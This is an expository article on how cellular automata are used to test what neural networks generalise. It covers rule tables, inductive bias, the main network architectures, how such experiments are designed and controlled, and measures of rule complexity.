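# Cellular automata as controlled tests of what neural networks generalise

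## What is a cellular automaton, and what is an inductive bias?

A cellular automaton is a row or grid of cells, each in one of a few possible states. At each step, all the cells update at once by one short local rule, under which a cell's next state depends only on its own current state and those of a few cells around it. John von Neumann and others studied such systems from the 1940s on, and Conway's Game of Life made them popular in the 1970s, as Spitznagel and Keuper recount in *A New Kind of Network?* (2026). Scientists have since used them to model fluids, traffic, crystal growth and ecosystems. Machine learning researchers also train neural networks to predict an automaton whose rule they know exactly, then compare each network's predictions with that rule. Its training covers only some of the possible cases. Its predictions for the others depend partly on how it is built and how it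 learns, and researchers call this influence its inductive bias.

### States, radius and rule table

Wolfram (1984), in *Computation Theory of Cellular Automata*, defined the one-dimensional case with two numbers, k and r. Each cell has one of k states, numbered from 0 to k − 1. At every time step each cell takes a new state that depends on 2r + 1 cells: itself and the r cells on either side. The number r is the radius. If a(i, t) stands for the state of cell i at time t, then

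a(i, t + 1) = φ[a(i − r, t), …, a(i + r, t)],

where the function φ is the same for every cell and every step. One combination of the states that φ reads, such as 110, is a neighbourhood pattern, and the list that gives the next state for every pattern is the rule table. Nothing in the definition is random, so the first row fixes all later ones.

The smallest interesting case has two states and radius 1. There are then eight neighbourhood patterns, and a rule is a choice of 0 or 1 for each. In *A New Kind of Science* Wolfram explains that he called these automata "elementary" because their rules are as simple as possible, and that he introduced the numbering for them in a 1983 paper. To number a rule, write the patterns in descending order from 111 to 000, write the next state under each, and read the eight digits as a binary number. Three rules that recur in the research on neural networks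 look like this:

| Pattern (left, cell, right) | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 110 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Rule 90 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Rule 150 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

For Rule 90 the digits are 01011010, and 64 + 16 + 8 + 2 = 90. Each table also has a shorter description. In *Supervised and unsupervised learning with numerical computation for the Wolfram cellular automata*, Tuo, Deng and colleagues (2025) write Rule 90 as the exclusive or (XOR) of the two neighbours. A cell's next state is 1 when exactly one neighbour is 1, regardless of its own state. Rule 150 is the XOR of all three cells, which is 1 when an odd number of them are 1. Both are parity rules, so flipping any one of the cells in the XOR always flips the output. Rule 110 is less regular. A cell in state 0 copies its right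 neighbour, and a cell in state 1 stays 1 unless both neighbours are 1.

Two steps of Rule 110 can be worked out by hand. Take eight cells and join the ends, so that cell 8 is the left neighbour of cell 1. (A grid whose opposite edges meet in the same way is a torus.)

| Cell | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Pattern | 100 | 001 | 010 | 101 | 011 | 110 | 101 | 010 |
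| After step 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Pattern | 101 | 011 | 111 | 111 | 111 | 111 | 111 | 110 |
| After step 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

All the cells have to update simultaneously. A program that updated the row in place from left to right would change cell 4 to 1 before it reached cell 5. It would then look up 111 instead of 011 for cell 5 and write a 0 where the automaton has a 1. In this example, a cell depends on three cells of the starting row after one step and on five after two steps. With a radius-r rule, a cell depends on at most 2rt + 1 cells of the starting row after t steps.

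### How many rules there are

An automaton with k states and radius r has k^(2r+1) neighbourhood patterns. Each pattern can lead to any of the k states, so there are k^(k^(2r+1)) possible rules. For the elementary automata that is 2^8 = 256, few enough to try every one. But two states and radius 2 give 32 patterns and about 4.3 billion rules, and three states and radius 1 give 27 patterns and about 7.6 trillion rules.

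The same count works in two dimensions, with the number of cells in the neighbourhood in place of 2r + 1. A binary rule that reads a 3-by-3 block has 2^9 = 512 possible input patterns, so there are 2^512 such rules, or roughly 10^154. Packard and Wolfram (1985), in *Two-Dimensional Cellular Automata*, concluded that for most families one can only sample rules at random and hope that the sample is typical. Experiments with neural networks face the same limit, and many restrict the family of rules before sampling from it.

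One common way to narrow the set of possible rules is to count a cell's live neighbours and ignore where they are. The Game of Life does this. Its cells are dead (0) or alive (1), and each has eight neighbours, including diagonal ones. A dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes alive. A live cell with two or three live neighbours stays alive, and every other cell is dead at the next step. Three live cells in a horizontal line on an otherwise empty grid illustrate the rule. The two end cells have one live neighbour each and die, the middle cell has two and survives, and the dead cells directly above and below the middle have three and come alive. The line is now vertical, and a step later it is horizontal again.

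Packard and Wolfram call rules of this kind "outer totalistic". Since the count of live neighbours runs from 0 to 8 and the cell itself has two states, the rule table shrinks from 512 rows to 18, and the family has 2^18 = 262,144 members. Guo and Liu (2026) use this family in *Why Do Conventional World Models Fail to Learn Cellular Automata?*, with half of the rules for training and half for testing. Some of the 18 rows cover many more of the 512 full patterns than others, because there are 56 ways to place three live neighbours and only one way to place none. In the Game of Life, only three rows lead to a live cell, but they cover 140 patterns. Such counts are a poor guide to how hard a rule is to learn, so judging that requires separate measures of complexity.

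### Inductive bias

Suppose someone has seen only the three rows of the worked example and knows that an elementary rule produced them. The two steps contain seven of the eight neighbourhood patterns, all except 000. Two rules therefore fit these rows: Rule 110, which sends 000 to 0, and Rule 111, which has the same table except that it sends 000 to 1. Cells 4, 5 and 6 of the third row all have the pattern 000, so the next row is 01000011 under Rule 110 but 01011111 under Rule 111.

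The data don't determine the output for 000, so learners that fit the examples perfectly must predict it on some other basis. One learner might go by similarity. Three patterns differ from 000 in a single cell: 100, 010 and 001. Their outputs in the table are 0, 1 and 1. The majority is 1, so this learner arrives at Rule 111. Another learner might prefer the table with fewer ones and arrive at Rule 110.

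*Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks* (Battaglia, Hamrick and colleagues, 2018) defines an inductive bias as whatever lets a learning algorithm prioritise one solution over another independently of the observed data. *Relational inductive biases on attention mechanisms* (Mijangos, Gutierrez-Vasques and colleagues, 2025) gives a stricter definition, which goes back to the computer scientist Tom Mitchell. If D is the training examples, x a new case and A(x, D) the learner's prediction for x, the inductive bias is a minimal set of assumptions B such that A(x, D) follows by deduction from B, D and x. In the example, D is the seven known entries, x is 000, and B for the first learner is the assumption that an unknown pattern has the same output as most patterns one flip away. The prediction that follows from these is 1.

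Whether a bias helps depends on the rule. Similarity is a sensible guide in much of ordinary life but a bad one for parity. In Rule 150, flipping any one cell of a pattern changes the output, so 000 gives 0 while 001, 010 and 100 all give 1. Gray (2026), in *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, proves that a range of similarity-based methods must therefore get a missing entry of Rule 150 wrong. No bias is right for all rules. Gilpin (2020) points out in *Cellular automata as convolutional neural networks* that if the rule could be any table, a learner cannot predict the output for a pattern it has never encountered. At best, experience with mostly one type of automaton can give it a well-founded expectation.

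Battaglia and colleagues list several sources of inductive bias in a neural network, including the architecture, the optimisation algorithm, penalties on large weights and the order in which training examples arrive. Architecture is the easiest of these to compare with an automaton, because it shows which cells can affect which.

### Four kinds of network

A neural network is a function with many numbers, called weights, that training adjusts. It consists of units in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function, often one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Kinds of network differ in which inputs each unit receives and which units must share weights.

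In a **fully connected network**, every unit receives the output of every unit in the previous layer, and all weights are independent. A single such layer from eight cells to eight cells has 64 weights, not counting the constants. The network starts with neither of an automaton's main properties, which are that each cell depends only on its neighbourhood and that every cell follows the same rule. It must learn that cell 5 depends only on cells 4 to 6, and what it learns there about the pattern 011 does not directly help at cell 2. It could in principle learn weights that are local and the same everywhere, but the textbook *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) calls this very unlikely unless the designer enforces those constraints.

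A **convolutional network** has locality, one rule for all positions and simultaneous updating built in before training begins, so it only has to learn the rule table. Each unit looks through a small filter, and the same filter weights apply at every position. A filter three cells wide has three weights, compared with 64 in the fully connected layer. If the input shifts by one cell, so does the output, a property called translation equivariance (*Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy*, 2025). On a ring, the filter must also wrap round the ends. The fit is especially close for the Game of Life because, as Ahmed notes in *It's Much Easier for Neural Networks to learn Game of Life Dynamics* (2026), a 3-by-3 filter covers exactly the cells that the rule depends on.

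Gilpin shows that a convolutional network can represent any cellular automaton. One layer applies filters to each cell's neighbourhood, and further layers, applied to each position separately, turn the result into the next state. For Rule 150, for example, a filter with the weights 1, 1, 1 gives the number of ones, s. The expression s − 2·max(0, s − 1) + 2·max(0, s − 2) then turns the values 0, 1, 2 and 3 into 0, 1, 0 and 1, as parity requires. However, training won't necessarily find such weights.

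A **recurrent network** processes a sequence one step at a time. It keeps a set of numbers, the hidden state, and combines it with each new input using the same function at every step. Battaglia and colleagues identify its bias as sequence and sameness over time. If each input is a whole row of the automaton, this bias matches the automaton's unchanging rule, but it doesn't determine how the network handles space, because the function may be fully connected or convolutional. If the inputs are instead the single cells of one row, from left to right, the network applies the same weights to every cell but processes each cell before receiving its right-hand neighbour.

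A **transformer** relies on self-attention. For each element of the input, here usually one cell, the network computes a weight for every element, including itself. These weights depend on the elements' contents, are positive and add up to one. The element's new value is the weighted sum of the contributions from all elements. Mijangos and colleagues prove that self-attention assumes every element is connected to every other, and that reordering the elements only reorders the outputs in the same way. Self-attention alone therefore carries no information about which cells are neighbours. In the first row of the worked example, cells 1 and 2 both hold a 0, so a transformer without further information would have to give them the same next state, although Rule 110 gives them different ones.

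*Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the transformer, adds to each element a set of numbers that encodes its position. These position embeddings may follow a fixed formula or be learned like the network's other weights. The network applies the same weights to every cell, so its design partly builds in a common rule for all positions, but it has to learn which positions are neighbours.

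The way a transformer encodes position is an inductive bias, and Guo and Liu measured how much it can matter. They trained small transformers on the Game of Life on an 8-by-8 torus, with the grid written as a string of 64 cells, row after row. A prediction counted as correct only if all 512 cells of the next eight grids were right. When each cell's position was its place in the string, 39.1% of predictions were correct, and 95% of the errors fell on the 28 cells at the border, where neighbours on the torus are far apart in the string. When the position gave row and column separately, with the same number of weights and the same starting values, 100% were correct. A version that learned a separate embedding for each position also reached 100%, so attention can learn the layout of a grid, at least for one fixed rule.

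### Training, validation and generalisation

A network learns an automaton from many pairs of rows, each consisting of a row and the one that follows it. The network's weights start random. For each batch of pairs, a loss function measures how far the predictions are from the true next rows, and an algorithm moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. After many repetitions, the predictions usually fit the training examples.

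Generalisation is success on cases that were not among the training examples. A network could fit its training examples by memorising them, so researchers hold other examples back. They use a validation set to choose settings such as the number of layers and to decide when to stop training. They use the test set only at the end, because a set that has guided such choices no longer gives an unbiased score.

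Gilpin trained a network on 500 random binary images of 10 by 10 cells, which contain about 50,000 neighbourhoods, or roughly a hundred for each of the 512 possible patterns. Training stopped once the network's rounded outputs contained no errors on a validation set a fifth as large. The network then also scored 100% on new test images. Gilpin warns against taking this for generalisation in the sense familiar from image classification, because the training data had already included all 512 patterns.

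Even the simplest automata have far more possible rows than patterns. The rows in Gray's experiments are 101 cells long, so there are 2^101 possible rows, about 2.5 × 10^30, and a randomly drawn test row will almost certainly be new. But an elementary rule has only eight patterns, and a single random row of that length will usually contain them all. To test a network on anything beyond the patterns it has already seen, an experimenter has to hide an entry of the table on purpose, as Gray does, or test on rules that the network never trained on, as Guo and Liu do.

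## Why test learning on cellular automata, and how is such a test built?

A cellular automaton's rule table gives a cell's correct next state in every case. An experimenter can also hold photographs or text back from a network, but nobody can write down the rule that produced them, so a high score may have the wrong cause and errors are hard to explain. Using automata, Guo and Liu traced errors to single rows of the rule table. One of their convolutional networks completed 99.7% of rollouts correctly on rules it had never trained on. Every run that fell short of 100% had failed to learn one of the two rarest combinations of a cell's state and its number of live neighbours, each accounting for about 0.2% of cells.

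Cellular automata also generate examples quickly. *CAX* (Faldor and Cully, 2025) presents a software library that simulates elementary automata 1,400 times faster than an older library, and the Game of Life 2,000 times faster. A network need never train on the same example twice, so its error on each new batch measures generalisation. Disselhoff and Wand (2023) used this method in *Relating Generalization in Deep Neural Networks to Sensitivity of Discrete Dynamical Systems*. In one experiment, their networks predicted a grid two steps ahead under rules in which each cell's next state depends on a 3-by-3 block. Over two steps, a cell depends on a 5-by-5 block, which has 2^25 (about 34 million) possible patterns. Training covered at most 2^19 of them, or one in 64. These networks therefore had to predict outputs for mostly new patterns, whereas Gilpin's network had trained on every pattern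 of its rule.

Another reason, which Gray gives, is that large language models train on so much text that experimenters can rarely rule out that it contained something close to a test question. This problem does not arise for a small transformer trained from scratch on generated rows, because all its training data are known. Language models have probably trained on descriptions of Rule 110 and the Game of Life, so testing them requires new rules from a large family. Lžičař (2025), in *CELLARC*, samples rules with two to six states and a radius of one to three. The rule tables range from 8 to 279,936 entries, so the number of states and the radius help to set the difficulty.

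### The Curtis–Hedlund–Lyndon theorem and the argument from physics

Cellular automata, like arithmetic, offer known answers and unlimited examples, but they also resemble physical processes, in which influence travels a limited distance in a given time and the same law holds everywhere and always. Disselhoff and Wand chose systems with these properties because of that resemblance. If the states are also discrete, such systems are exactly the cellular automata. Gustav Hedlund published the theorem that proves this equivalence in 1969 and credited Morton Curtis and Roger Lyndon as co-discoverers.

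The theorem concerns functions F that turn one infinite row of cells into another, where each cell has one of finitely many states. Such a function is a cellular automaton if and only if it meets two conditions:

- F is translation equivariant: if the row shifts, so does the result.
- F is continuous, which here means that for any row, some finite block of its cells is enough to determine the new state of a given cell.

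Every automaton meets both conditions. The converse is surprising because the second condition allows the block to be longer for some rows than for others. The proof uses the compactness of the set of all infinite rows over finitely many states. Compactness implies that finitely many blocks cover every possible row, so the longest of them gives a single radius that always suffices. By the first condition, the rule for one cell then holds for every cell.

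The theorem holds only if the number of states is finite. Suppose instead that each cell contains an integer n and copies the cell n places to its right. This rule is the same everywhere, and each new state depends on only two cells, but no fixed radius is large enough for every n. The theorem is also of little use on small rings. On a ring of 20 cells, any function that treats all positions alike is an automaton if the radius can be large enough to cover the whole ring, so the experimenter imposes locality by keeping the radius small.

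Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick (2016) argue in *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?* that natural data share these properties, and that this helps explain the success of neural networks. A function that gives the probability that a million-pixel greyscale image shows a cat must assign a value to each of 256^1,000,000 possible images. Networks with a few million weights can represent only a minute fraction of such functions. The paper argues that these networks still work because the laws of physics generate an equally special fraction of all possible data, since interactions are mostly local, the laws have symmetries, and the formulas combine few variables at a time.

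*DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) objects that pointing to a class of simple functions does not explain how networks find the functions that matter, which recognise something as large as a dog from individual pixels. Automata allow a more direct test of the physical argument, because an experimenter can remove one property at a time. *Probing the Inductive Bias of Neural Networks through Learning Random Cellular Automata* (2026) did this with properties such as locality and chaotic dynamics. Common physical principles helped networks learn, and some were essential, but together they did not explain which patterns the networks could learn. The resemblance to physics is a good reason to study automata, but showing whether the results carry over to real data requires separate evidence.

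### Five kinds of test

"Generalisation" can mean several things here, depending on what is new in the test.

| Kind of test | What is new | Example |
|---|---|---|
| New initial conditions | The starting rows | Train on some starting rows of Rule 110, test on others |
| Missing table entry | The output for one pattern | Hide every output for 000 during training, then test on 000 |
| Held-out rules | The whole rule table | Train on 200 elementary rules, then show a few rows of another and ask for the next |
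| More time steps | The length of the rollout | Train on single steps, then predict ten in a row |
| Larger grids | The number of cells | Train on rows of 32 cells, test on rows of 1,000 |

Testing on new initial conditions is the least demanding test, but it suits comparisons between rules. In *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization*, Lee and No (2026) trained transformers to predict the next eight rows from a row of 20 cells. They used the same starting rows for Rules 110, 90 and 150 and kept the network and training settings fixed, so any difference in learning had to come from the rules.

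When the test rules are held out of training, the network has to infer the rule from its input. Burtsev (2024), in *Learning Elementary Cellular Automata with Transformers*, drew rules at random from the 4.3 billion with two states and radius 2, and used no test rule in training. Each input contained ten successive rows of 20 cells. If all 32 neighbourhood patterns were equally common, it would take about 6.5 rows on average for all of them to appear. Aach, Goebbert and Jitsev (2021), in *Generalization over different cellular automata rules*, had already used a graded series of tests that extended to unseen rules.

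Testing on larger grids shows whether a network has learned something that holds at every position. A convolutional network can apply its filters to a grid of any size, but a fully connected network cannot accept the extra cells. A transformer that learns a separate embedding for each position has no trained embeddings for the new positions. *On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a strictly local network, itself a kind of cellular automaton, that was trained on additions of length 16 and scored 100% at length 1,000,000.

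### One experiment, from rule to score

Guo and Liu's main experiment combines new rules with longer predictions. They randomly chose half of the outer totalistic rules for training. For each example, they ran one rule on an 8-by-8 torus to produce 16 grids. A network received the first eight and had to predict the other eight.

Some of these examples cannot be solved from the grids given. If a dead cell with seven live neighbours occurs for the first time in the eighth grid, for instance, the earlier grids don't show what happens to such a cell next, so even a perfect reasoner would have to guess. Guo and Liu removed these examples, a third of the total, from both the training and the ordinary test data. A simple procedure always solves the rest. For each cell, it finds an earlier cell with the same state and number of live neighbours, then copies the earlier cell's next state.

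The experiment has four levels:

1. The rule is always the Game of Life.
2. The rules come from the training half, but the grids are new.
3. The rules come from the held-out half.
4. The rules are held out, and the observed grids lack a table row that the prediction needs.

To make the fourth level solvable, Guo and Liu used only rules in which flipping the current state of a cell with three or four live neighbours also flips its next state. A network that has learned this in training can predict such a cell's next state by reversing the outcome for the opposite starting state.

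The score is again the share of rollouts with all 512 cells correct, which is much stricter than the share of correct cells. If a network got 99.9% of cells right and its errors were independent, it would complete only 0.999^512, or about 60%, of rollouts without a mistake. A standard convolutional network predicted 96.3% of cells correctly on held-out rules but completed only 18.9% of rollouts, so it mostly failed to infer the rules despite its high accuracy on individual cells. Guo and Liu generally averaged scores over three training runs, using the scores from the end of training instead of each run's best.

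### Controls

A rule held out for testing may already be in the training set under a different number. For example, reversing every pattern in the table of Rule 110, so that 100 becomes 001, gives Rule 124. Any sequence of rows under Rule 124, read from right to left, is a sequence under Rule 110. Swapping 0 and 1 in the patterns and outputs of Rule 110 gives Rule 137, and making both changes gives Rule 193. An experimenter can prevent this leak by keeping all versions of a rule on the same side of the train-test split.

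The 256 elementary rules form 88 such classes. Reflection leaves 64 rules unchanged, swapping the states leaves 16 unchanged, and doing both also leaves 16 unchanged. Doing neither leaves all 256 unchanged. By a standard counting formula, the number of classes is the average of these four counts: (256 + 64 + 16 + 16) / 4 = 88.

How much a leak matters depends on the size of the rule family. Burtsev trained on 950,000 examples, each with its own random rule. Even with three equivalent versions of each test rule, the chance that one of them was in training is below 0.1%. In Guo and Liu's family, rules depend only on the number of live neighbours, so reflection leaves them unchanged, but swapping the states turns almost every rule into a different rule in the family. If the rules are split randomly in half, about half the held-out rules will therefore have an equivalent rule in training. This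 probably had little effect on their results, since even training on the same rule helped only slightly. The standard convolutional network completed 22.6% of rollouts on training rules, compared with 18.9% on held-out ones.

Scores also need a baseline. Rule 128 outputs 1 only for the pattern 111, so a network that always answers 0 gets 7/8 of the cells right on random rows with equal numbers of zeros and ones. In the Game of Life, guessing that every cell will be dead scores 73% on random grids with equal numbers of live and dead cells. In one of Gray's experiments, transformers trained on single steps scored 63.1% on eight hidden entries of a radius-2 rule, only slightly above the 62.5% that a constant guess scores.

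Networks that differ only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights, can also perform very differently. Gray hid one entry of Rule 150 at a time and trained ten transformers for each of the eight entries. After 50 passes through the training data, 8 of the 80 runs had succeeded. With 220 passes, 47 of 60 runs succeeded on the entries that had failed at first. Reporting only the shorter runs would have made the task look nearly impossible. But more training does not always help. At each of the two largest transformer sizes that Guo and Liu tried, one run in three never did better than a predictor that ignores the observed grids, which completes 4.1% of rollouts. Neither 200,000 training steps nor a lower learning rate got any of these runs above that baseline.

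Averages can hide such failures. For example, So and colleagues recorded how many updates a network needed to reach a given accuracy, with a limit of 50,000. Runs that never reached that accuracy have no count, so the average covers only the successful ones. A rule that one run in nine learns quickly could appear easier than a rule that all nine learn slowly, unless the number of failures is reported with the average.

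Differences in performance between architectures can partly reflect how well each was tuned. Guo and Liu had one type of model generate its eight grids either all at once or one after another, using the same weights. Generating them one after another raised the share of correct rollouts from 4.7% to 76.3% with one training recipe, and from 4.5% to 27.9% with another. The size of the improvement therefore depended heavily on the recipe. Conclusions are safest when two networks differ in only one feature, or when the experimenter fixes the effort spent on each in advance.

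### Representing, finding and preferring a rule

A network might get a rule wrong for three reasons: no setting of its weights computes the rule, such weights exist but training did not find them, or several rules fit the training data and the network learned one the experimenter did not intend.

It is possible to prove mathematically whether a network can represent a rule. Gilpin did this for convolutional networks, and Gray proves that a single standard transformer block can compute any elementary rule exactly. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) supports the same conclusion by giving a short program for one step of any elementary automaton, written in a language designed to describe what transformers can compute. Disselhoff and Wand ensured that their networks could represent the rules by stacking one module per time step, each able to represent any 3-by-3 rule. Without such a guarantee,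 a network can fail for a trivial reason. For example, Guo and Liu's standard diffusion model, which starts from noise and refines all eight predicted grids together, was connected to only the four most recent observed grids, so it could not use all the evidence.

It takes experiments to find out whether training finds the right weights. Ahmed describes a gap between the smallest networks that can compute the Game of Life with weights set by hand and the larger ones that learn it reliably from examples. Whether a small network learns the rule depends on the seed, the training budget and the settings, so showing that training fails requires many runs.

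A network's inductive bias, meaning its preference among answers that fit the data, shows in isolation only where the data leave the answer open. Hiding an entry in the rule table does not guarantee that. If the network trains on single steps, the hidden output does not affect the loss, so the network's answer reflects its preference. If it trains on several steps in a row, a wrong value at a hidden cell leads to errors at visible cells one step later. Gray checked this with an equation solver and found that one step never determined the hidden outputs, but two steps always did. A network that gets the entry wrong after multi-step training has therefore failed to find an answer that its data determined.

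## How is the complexity of a rule measured and varied?

An experimenter has to decide what makes a rule complex before testing whether complex rules are harder to learn than simple ones. Some measures depend only on the rule table. Others depend on the pattern the automaton produces, which can be very complicated even when the table is short.

### Wolfram's four classes

Wolfram (1984), in *Universality and Complexity in Cellular Automata*, ran many one-dimensional automata from random starting rows and sorted the resulting patterns into four classes:

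- Class 1: all cells end up in the same state.
- Class 2: separate structures remain, which stay fixed or repeat.
- Class 3: the pattern is chaotic.
- Class 4: complex local structures form, and some last a long time.

Wolfram explains in *Four Classes of Behavior* that the classes are numbered in order of increasing complexity, so class 4 counts as more complex than chaos. The classes rest on visual judgement, which can change. In 1984 Wolfram assigned every elementary automaton to one of the first three classes, but he later moved Rule 110 to class 4. A rule's class can also depend on the starting rows tried.

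An experimenter can pick rules from a chosen class, but enlarging the neighbourhood also changes the share of rules in each class. Wolfram counted the classes among totalistic rules, whose output depends only on the sum of the states in the neighbourhood. For two states, class 3, the chaotic class, made up 25% of the rules at radius 1, 53% at radius 2 and 73% at radius 3. Class 4 made up at most 7% of any family he counted. A random sample of rules with many inputs will therefore be mostly chaotic.

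### Langton's lambda

Langton (1990), in *Computation at the Edge of Chaos*, looked for a number that would predict the type of behaviour from the table. He chose one state as the resting state, usually 0. If the table has N entries and q of them give the resting state, then

λ = (N − q) / N.

At λ = 0, every cell is in the quiescent state after one step. With n states, the outputs in the rule table are most mixed at λ = 1 − 1/n, where all states are equally common.

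Langton set λ in two ways. He either built each table from scratch, giving every entry a non-resting output with probability λ, or started with a table of resting outputs and replaced a few at a time, which shows how one table changes as λ rises. In an example with four states and radius 2, on a ring of 128 cells, the pattern settled within about ten steps at λ = 0.2. It took almost 1,000 steps at 0.45 and about 12,000 at 0.5. Above 0.5 the automaton was chaotic, and at 0.75 it looked random after a single step. Langton compared this change to a phase transition, such as melting, and placed Wolfram's class 4 at the boundary between order and chaos.

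Different sequences of tables crossed the boundary at different values of lambda, and some rules were chaotic even at very low lambda. Langton also warned that lambda is only a rough guide for automata with two states and three-cell neighbourhoods, which is the elementary case. Rule 204 copies every cell unchanged and Rule 30 is chaotic, yet both have a lambda of 1/2. Renaming the states can also change lambda. It is 5/8 for Rule 110 but 3/8 for Rule 137, which is the same automaton with 0 and 1 swapped.

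These problems matter when lambda is used as a label. Lžičař classes all rules with lambda above 0.5 as chaotic. That would include Rule 255, which has a lambda of 1 but turns every cell to 1 in one step.

### Perturbation sensitivity

Disselhoff and Wand used the probability that flipping one randomly chosen input cell changes the output. For a rule f with m binary inputs, this is

PS(f) = average over all patterns x and all m single flips of |f(x) − f(x with that cell flipped)|.

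A constant rule has a sensitivity of 0, a parity rule that reads all its cells has a sensitivity of 1, and a rule table filled at random has a sensitivity of about 0.5.

An elementary rule has 12 pairs of patterns that differ in one cell, four for each position. In Rule 110, the output changes in one of the four pairs that differ in the left cell, three of those that differ in the centre cell and three of those that differ in the right cell, so the sensitivity is 7/12.

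If a two-state rule table is filled at random, lambda determines its expected sensitivity. Two entries differ with probability 2λ(1 − λ), so the expected sensitivity is 0.18 at λ = 0.1 and 0.5 at λ = 0.5. The sensitivity of a structured table can differ greatly from these values. Rules 204 and 150 both have λ = 1/2, but their sensitivities are 1/3 and 1 respectively.

### The size of the input space

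A simpler approach is to count the patterns a rule has to distinguish. Lei, Zanchettin and colleagues (2024), in *Computational experiments with cellular-automata generated images reveal intrinsic limitations*, define

S = (1 + k) ln n,

where n is the number of states and k is the number of neighbours. (In Wolfram's notation, k is the number of states.) Since there are n^(1+k) patterns, S is the natural logarithm of the number of table entries. Four states with two neighbours and two states with five neighbours both give 64 entries, so S is 4.16 in both cases.

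S is the easiest measure to vary. Lei and colleagues used two to six states and 2 to 20 neighbours, and drew five rules at random for each combination. But S is the same for every rule in a family. All 256 elementary rules have S = ln 8, or about 2.08, including Rule 0, which turns every cell to 0. A relation between S and learning therefore describes typical rules in a family and may not hold for a particular one.

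### The entropy of cell states over time

Cell entropy is a property of the pattern, so someone has to run the automaton to measure it. If p_j(s) is the share of time steps that cell j spends in state s, Lžičař defines H as the average over all cells of

−Σ p_j(s) log₂ p_j(s).

H is 0 if no cell ever changes, and at most 1 bit for two states or 2.58 bits for six. In the three rows of Rule 110 worked out by hand earlier, cell 8 is always in state 1, so it contributes 0 bits. Each of the other seven cells spends two steps in one state and one in the other, which contributes 0.918 bits, so H, the average over all eight cells, is 0.80 bits.

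H ignores the order of the states. Rule 51 flips every cell at every step, so each cell alternates between 0 and 1. Over an even number of rows, H reaches its maximum of 1, although the pattern is trivial to predict. Wolfram's temporal entropy avoids this problem by taking the entropy of blocks of T successive states and dividing it by T. Under Rule 51 only two blocks can occur, one starting with 0 and one with 1. Their entropy is at most 1 bit, so the result approaches zero as T grows.

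No setting fixes H in advance. An experimenter generates many automata, measures them and keeps those in the desired range.

### Lower-order signals

So and colleagues asked how much a learner could predict before it knew the whole rule. Their measure G_m is the largest reduction in uncertainty about a cell's next state that an ideal predictor can achieve from at most m of the cells the rule reads:

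G_m = log₂ n − min H(Y | X_U),

where Y is the next state, U is any set of at most m of those cells, and H(Y | X_U) is the uncertainty in bits that remains once their states are known. For two states, log₂ n is 1. G0 measures the advantage from one output being more common than the other. G3 is always 1 for elementary rules, because three cells determine the output.

Rule 30 sends 100, 011, 010 and 001 to 1 and the other patterns to 0. Half the outputs are 1, so G0 = 0. The output is the opposite of the left cell in three of the four patterns where that cell is 0, and in three of the four where it is 1. Guessing from the left cell alone is therefore right three times in four, which leaves 0.811 bits of uncertainty, so G1 = 0.189. Neither of the other cells helps on its own. When the left and centre cells are both known, the output is certain if the centre cell is 1 and equally likely to be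 0 or 1 if the centre cell is 0, so G2 = 0.5.

These values assume that all patterns are equally common. An experimenter can therefore change the signals by changing how often each pattern appears, while keeping the rule fixed. For Rule 90, G1 is 0 when all patterns are equally common, but about 0.12 when each cell is independently 1 with probability 0.7.

### Four rules compared

| Measure | Rule 110 | Rule 90 | Rule 150 | Rule 30 |
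|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wolfram's class | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Lambda | 5/8 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Perturbation sensitivity | 7/12 | 2/3 | 1 | 2/3 |
| S | 2.08 | 2.08 | 2.08 | 2.08 |
| G0 | 0.046 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| G1 | 0.094 | 0 | 0 | 0.189 |
| G2 | 0.750 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| G3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Rules 90 and 30 agree in the first four rows but are very different. Rule 90 is linear: if a starting row is the XOR of two others, each later row is the XOR of the corresponding rows produced from those two. This gives Rule 90 a shortcut for computing distant steps, and from a single 1 it produces a regular pattern of nested triangles. Rule 30 is the XOR of the left cell with "centre or right", and the "or" makes the rule nonlinear. From a single 1 it produces a pattern that looks random, and nobody knows a comparable shortcut for computing it.

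The lower-order signals distinguish these two rules, but they cannot measure the complexity of the pattern either. Rule 232 gives each cell the majority state among itself and its two neighbours. It has the same lambda and G0 to G3 values as Rule 30, yet from a random row it soon settles into frozen blocks.

The complexity of a rule's table, the complexity of the pattern it produces and the difficulty of learning it are therefore three different things. Rule 150 can be described in one line, but a learner does no better than chance until it combines all three cells. Rule 110 is in the highest of the four classes, yet it was the easiest of the three rules that So and colleagues gave their transformers. In *Probing the Inductive Bias of Neural Networks through Learning Random Cellular Automata*, the number of parts that a learner must consider together predicted success well. This measure is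 more like the lower-order signals than lambda.

### Rule families

An experimenter who needs many rules usually draws them from a family, and the choice affects all these measures.

**Random tables** are made by choosing the output for each entry independently. This method can produce any rule, but large random tables nearly all have similar sensitivity. For binary rules on a 3-by-3 block, sensitivity has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of only 0.01. A random sample of these rules therefore contains almost none with low or high sensitivity, and it almost never includes a linear rule.

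Totalistic rules need one output for each possible sum of the cell values in a neighbourhood. With two states and radius 2 there are six sums, so only 64 of the 4.3 billion possible rules are totalistic. Wolfram found their patterns typical of automata in general, but they are not typical as learning problems, because a network that has learned to count can work out the outputs for neighbourhoods it has never seen. Sensitivity varies much more among outer totalistic rules, which include the Game of Life, than among random tables. If the 18 outputs of an outer totalistic rule are random, the mean sensitivity is still 0.5, but the standard deviation is 0.15.

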